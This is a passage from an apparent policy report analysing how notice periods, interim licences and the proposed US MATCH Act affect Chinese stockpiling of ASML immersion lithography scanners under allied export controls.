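Every row except the last is based on the assumption that officials would have refused the licences. Whether they refused matters more than the effective date. If the Dutch rule had taken effect in March but the government had still licensed every existing contract until December, the rule would have stopped almost nothing.

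Some buyers would also have switched to the NXT:1980i, which only a broader interim rule would have affected.

Buyers would get the least warning if all three governments agreed on everything before any announcement and published their rules on the same day. Buyers could not then use one country's rule to predict another's. But secrecy is difficult when governments need to consult companies and answer to parliaments. Newspapers reported the January 2023 agreement almost immediately, although its terms stayed secret. A coalition could reduce the risk of a leak by first agreeing only on a date and a temporary freeze, and negotiating the technical list afterwards.

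Making a rule effective on publication is simpler, because a government can do it alone. This would have eliminated the 63 days between the rule's publication in the Dutch gazette and the start of the licence requirement. Exporters would have had to stop shipments first and work out the details later, which would be a significant burden for a company with hundreds of products but a small one for ASML.

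An interim licence requirement would also have covered the drafting period. The Dutch government could have required a licence for every immersion scanner from 8 March 2023, then released the older models once it had written the final definition. The United States has done something similar with individual companies. In August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its best AI chips to China, and it did not publish the general rule until October. An interim requirement would have delayed ASML's sales of older scanners by a few months, but the company could have delivered some of them to other customers in the meantime.

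Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American officials had asked ASML to voluntarily stop some shipments already scheduled to Chinese customers, some weeks before the temporary licences ran out. The Dutch government then withdrew part of a licence, which affected a few customers at most. The request came about nine months after the Dutch announcement, when ASML had already shipped most of the year's machines.

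Even an early request would have put ASML in an awkward position. A company that breaks a contract can usually defend itself in court if its government has banned the sale, but its defense is much weaker if it was only following a foreign government's request. It therefore has good reason to wait for a formal order.

Governments can also limit deliveries under existing contracts without cancelling all of them. A blanket exemption for these contracts does little to prevent stockpiling when machines take a year or more to arrive. In 2023, such an exemption would have covered most of ASML's sales to China.

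A better exemption would have kept the original delivery dates. If a chipmaker had ordered four scanners in 2022, to arrive every six months from July 2023, it would have received the one due in July but could not have brought the other three forward to December. Alternatively, the government could have exempted only orders placed before 7 October 2022, when buyers had less reason to expect a Dutch rule. Either condition would have let through genuine old orders while stopping some of the rush, and ASML had the records to prove which orders qualified.

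### Using American jurisdiction until allies act

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the American parts in ASML's scanners, such as Cymer's lasers, could give Washington authority over the whole machine. According to ChinaTalk, if a foreign company ignored the rule, the United States could cut it off from American technology, fine it and seize its assets.

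Using the rule in October 2022 would have stopped every restricted scanner that reached China in the following year. It would also have overridden the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose help Washington needed for inspections, licensing and later controls. ASML would have had a strong reason to replace its American parts, though it probably could not have replaced Cymer's lasers quickly. Fedasiuk and Torres favor using the rule only after diplomacy has failed.

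A milder form of this approach worked reasonably well on a small scale. The American controls of November 2023 on the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i exempted countries that had their own controls on the machines. The Netherlands introduced its controls 295 days later. The factories covered by the American rule were subject to controls throughout that delay, and the Dutch government regained its authority as soon as it acted.

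### Two fast rules in 2024

The Dutch government gave one day's notice of its September 2024 extension, but the case is a poor test of whether short notice prevents stockpiling. Buyers already had warning from the American rule ten months earlier, and TrendForce noted in December 2025 that most Chinese factories could still get the scanners after the extension.

The Netherlands announced its controls on measurement and inspection equipment in January 2025 and put them into effect on 1 April, 76 days later, rather than giving one day's notice again.

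The American rule of 2 December 2024 officially gave buyers almost no notice. Most of it took effect immediately, though companies had until 31 December to comply with some parts. The rule restricted more types of equipment and added 140 companies to the US government's list of restricted organisations. Fedasiuk and Torres note that it also limited software that helps older scanners with multipatterning.

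Officials seem to have eliminated the formal notice period but left most of the actual warning in place, since buyers still had months to act. Bloomberg had reported in July that Washington was threatening its allies with the foreign direct product rule, and other reports about the planned measures followed. Lam Research's 2024 sales to the companies most at risk jumped, which suggests that buyers used the time.

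The United States also made a concession to win its allies' consent. The rule extended American authority over foreign-made equipment but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, the two countries that mattered most.

Expected American rules explain less of the 2024 buying than Briefly's *ASML shrugs off China slump with faith in AI chip demand* suggests. The article says China at one point generated almost half of ASML's sales because its chipmakers were rushing to order before US restrictions. But China's share peaked in the first quarter of 2024, and with lead times of 12 to 18 months, customers must have ordered most of those machines in 2022 or early 2023.

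### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026 to end the grace period for allies. The bill would require licences for all immersion scanners going to China, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", and set a policy of refusing them. It would also cover some etching and deposition equipment, as well as parts. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

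The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* has sponsors from both parties, including Pete Ricketts and Chuck Schumer. Both versions threaten allies with unilateral American controls, and ChinaTalk found that they differed mainly in tone. The House version sets this timetable:

| Time after the act becomes law | What the US government must do |
|---|---|
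| Immediately | Begin talks with allied supplier countries |
| 60 days | Send Congress a list of the equipment and factories covered |
| 90 days | Tell Congress which allies have not adopted matching controls |
| 150 days | Publish its own rules, and either certify that all allies have acted or list those that have not |
| Up to 240 days | Meet the same deadline, if it has used a one-time waiver |
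| 5 years | The act expires |

If an ally has not acted by the deadline, the US government must extend American controls to that country's equipment. It can do this by claiming authority over whole machines, by restricting what foreign companies may do with American parts, or both. It may lift these controls once the ally adopts equivalent ones.

The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says the unilateral controls would follow if allies could not "demonstrate progress" within 150 days. The House text is stricter because it requires allies to have implemented the controls by then, and progress short of that only helps the government justify the waiver.

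To use the bill's waiver, officials must certify that the extra time is in the national interest despite the risk of further stockpiling, and describe what they have done to prevent it. But the bill requires no measures against stockpiling during the first 150 days. A freeze or an interim licence requirement from the day the act becomes law would close this gap.

The timetable is longer than the Dutch one. If the president signed the act on 31 December 2026, for example, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or on 28 August with the waiver. Buyers would have had 423 or 513 days' warning from the bill's introduction, compared with 177 days for the Dutch rule of 2023.

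Some new orders could still reach China before the deadline in May 2027. A scanner ordered in April or May 2026 could arrive in time if the lead time is 12 months, but not if it is 18 months, even with the waiver.

Older orders would be delivered in any case. China has been buying up to 90 DUV scanners a year, according to a Centre for Technology & Statecraft analysis summarised in HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026). The similar figure for 2024 suggests that these are immersion scanners. If so, at 90 a year, about 37 immersion scanners would arrive in 150 days and 59 in 240 days. The larger number is about as many as China bought in all of 2023.

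Officials could act before the bill's deadlines. The bill also keeps the exemption from normal rule-making procedure, so the new rules could take effect on publication.

By late November 2026 the act had not passed. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the Senate's version of that bill included it, according to the engineer @lithos_graphein, who writes that this version would end servicing as well as sales. The House bill, as introduced, also restricted servicing, so the House may have changed its position since. Negotiators could still alter the text, according to a Digitimes report summarised by iFeng, a Chinese news site.

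### The reported three-year reserve

Reports in September 2026 that Chinese companies had about three years' worth of scanners all go back to one Financial Times article about two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC. Dexter (2026), in *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы*, credits the newspaper and says the machines should last for roughly three years of expansion. Taiwan's Liberty Times cites the same source and names the same two companies.

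The three-year figure therefore applies only to the two companies. Nobody has reported a three-year reserve for China as a whole or for SMIC. The figure also depends on how quickly they plan to expand, and neither Dexter nor the Liberty Times gives a number of machines.

The reserve is also separate from the 343 immersion scanners that Shilov describes as stockpiled, most of which appear to be in use.

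The one contrary account is weak. In October 2025, an anonymous forum user called huemens, posting in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, paraphrased an unnamed speaker as saying that Chinese factories had installed every machine ASML had delivered. Even if this was true then, the memory makers could have built up their reserve in the next eleven months.

If the Financial Times is right, a ban on new sales would not limit the two companies' supply of scanners until about September 2029. By then, an act signed at the end of 2026 would be more than halfway through its term, which would end at the end of 2031. The act would affect the companies sooner if they ran short of etching machines, parts or service, which the bill also restricts.

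### What research on sanctions says about speed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, 2007), the best-known study of sanctions used since the First World War, advises governments to impose sanctions quickly and at full strength. It argues that gradual sanctions give the target time to find other suppliers and adapt its economy.

Other researchers have questioned both the evidence and the advice. Robert Pape argued in 1997 that only 5 of the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the study held up, which makes it hard to learn what works from them. Peter van Bergeijk and Charles van Marrewijk argued in 1995 that sanctions can need time to work, because a target learns only gradually how much they will cost it. Daniel Drezner found in 2003 that threats often win concessions before any sanctions begin, so a government that imposes sanctions without warning may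 lose its best chance of a deal.

These criticisms matter less for chipmaking equipment. Van Bergeijk, van Marrewijk and Drezner were writing about sanctions meant to change what a government does, whereas the equipment controls were meant to keep machines out of China's factories. A warning has little value for that purpose unless the coalition is willing to drop the control in return for something, because every scanner that arrives between the warning and the control can make chips for years.

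The advice of Hufbauer and his coauthors is still difficult to follow, because they also warn that large coalitions are hard to assemble and hold together. A small coalition would be enough for lithography, since the United States, the Netherlands and Japan account for nearly all supply from outside China. But Washington cannot quickly restrict exports of Dutch scanners without either Dutch consent or a serious dispute.

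### Objections to moving faster

Companies value legal certainty because sudden rules can leave them with half-built machines and angry customers. ASML plans production more than a year ahead. But governments could stop further shipments and still protect companies by letting machines already in transit arrive, compensating manufacturers for cancelled contracts and helping them find other buyers. In 2023, ASML might have had to wait to resell its machines because other customers had postponed some of their orders, but it could probably have sold most of them eventually.

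The loss of research funding would also have been manageable. The 7–25 restricted scanners were worth perhaps €0.6–2.1 billion. At ASML's gross margin of about 51%, losing all these sales would have cut its gross profit by €0.3–1.1 billion, or 8–27% of the roughly €4 billion it spent on research that year. This is the worst case, since it assumes that ASML never sold any of the machines to other customers.

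The MATCH Act would cost ASML much more. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. That is most of ASML's expected 2026 sales in China, and more than the Bank of America estimate of 14–15% of its revenue would suggest. American companies also depend on China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned $19 billion there in their 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. But these losses come from the breadth and permanence of a ban, and a longer notice period would only postpone them.

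Getting allies to consent is a more serious problem. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch government called the US MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The government cited sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Dutch members of parliament backed the government, and some wanted protective measures at the European level, iFeng reports.

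A Dutch government that feels coerced could comply slowly, enforce the rules half-heartedly or refuse to help next time. The United States could reduce this risk by offering something in return for quick action, such as paying part of the compensation or giving an assurance that American companies will not sell comparable machines to the customers ASML loses. The House bill asks officials to assess incentives for allies but doesn't fund any.

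China might retaliate, as Fedasiuk and Torres expect, and it has done so after both slow and fast controls. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rule, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On 3 December 2024, the day after the new American rule, it banned exports of both metals to the United States. This suggests that China responds more to the controls themselves than to how much notice they give. A slow timetable gives allies time to stockpile the metals they might lose, but they could do that before announcing any controls.

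The remaining objection is that stockpiling has an upside for the coalition, because each imported machine takes a sale from a Chinese toolmaker. In a strong version of this argument, the engineer @lithos_graphein says that Nikon builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still cannot get them into advanced factories, because chipmakers stay with the machines they know. A Chinese newcomer should find it even harder to get its scanners into those factories as long as China can buy some from ASML.

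Competition from imports has not held Chinese toolmakers back much in most types of equipment. The toolmakers' share of Chinese factories' purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and passed 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. In lithography it was only 18%, mostly for simpler machines. Since the end of 2025, factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese suppliers, which guarantees those suppliers some customers regardless of what foreign companies are allowed to sell.

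The argument is more convincing for scanners. According to Dexter, CXMT and YMTC bought ASML machines rather than wait for Chinese ones, and a reserve lasting until 2029 could deprive Aishengna of two important customers just when it needs experience in real factories. But this supports continuing to sell scanners, whereas a notice period followed by a ban first gives Chinese chipmakers the foreign machines they need for the next few years and then gives Chinese toolmakers a market without foreign competition. Xiang Ligang, an industry analyst quoted by Zhang, expects China's lithography machines to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030, which is about when the memory makers' reserve would run out.
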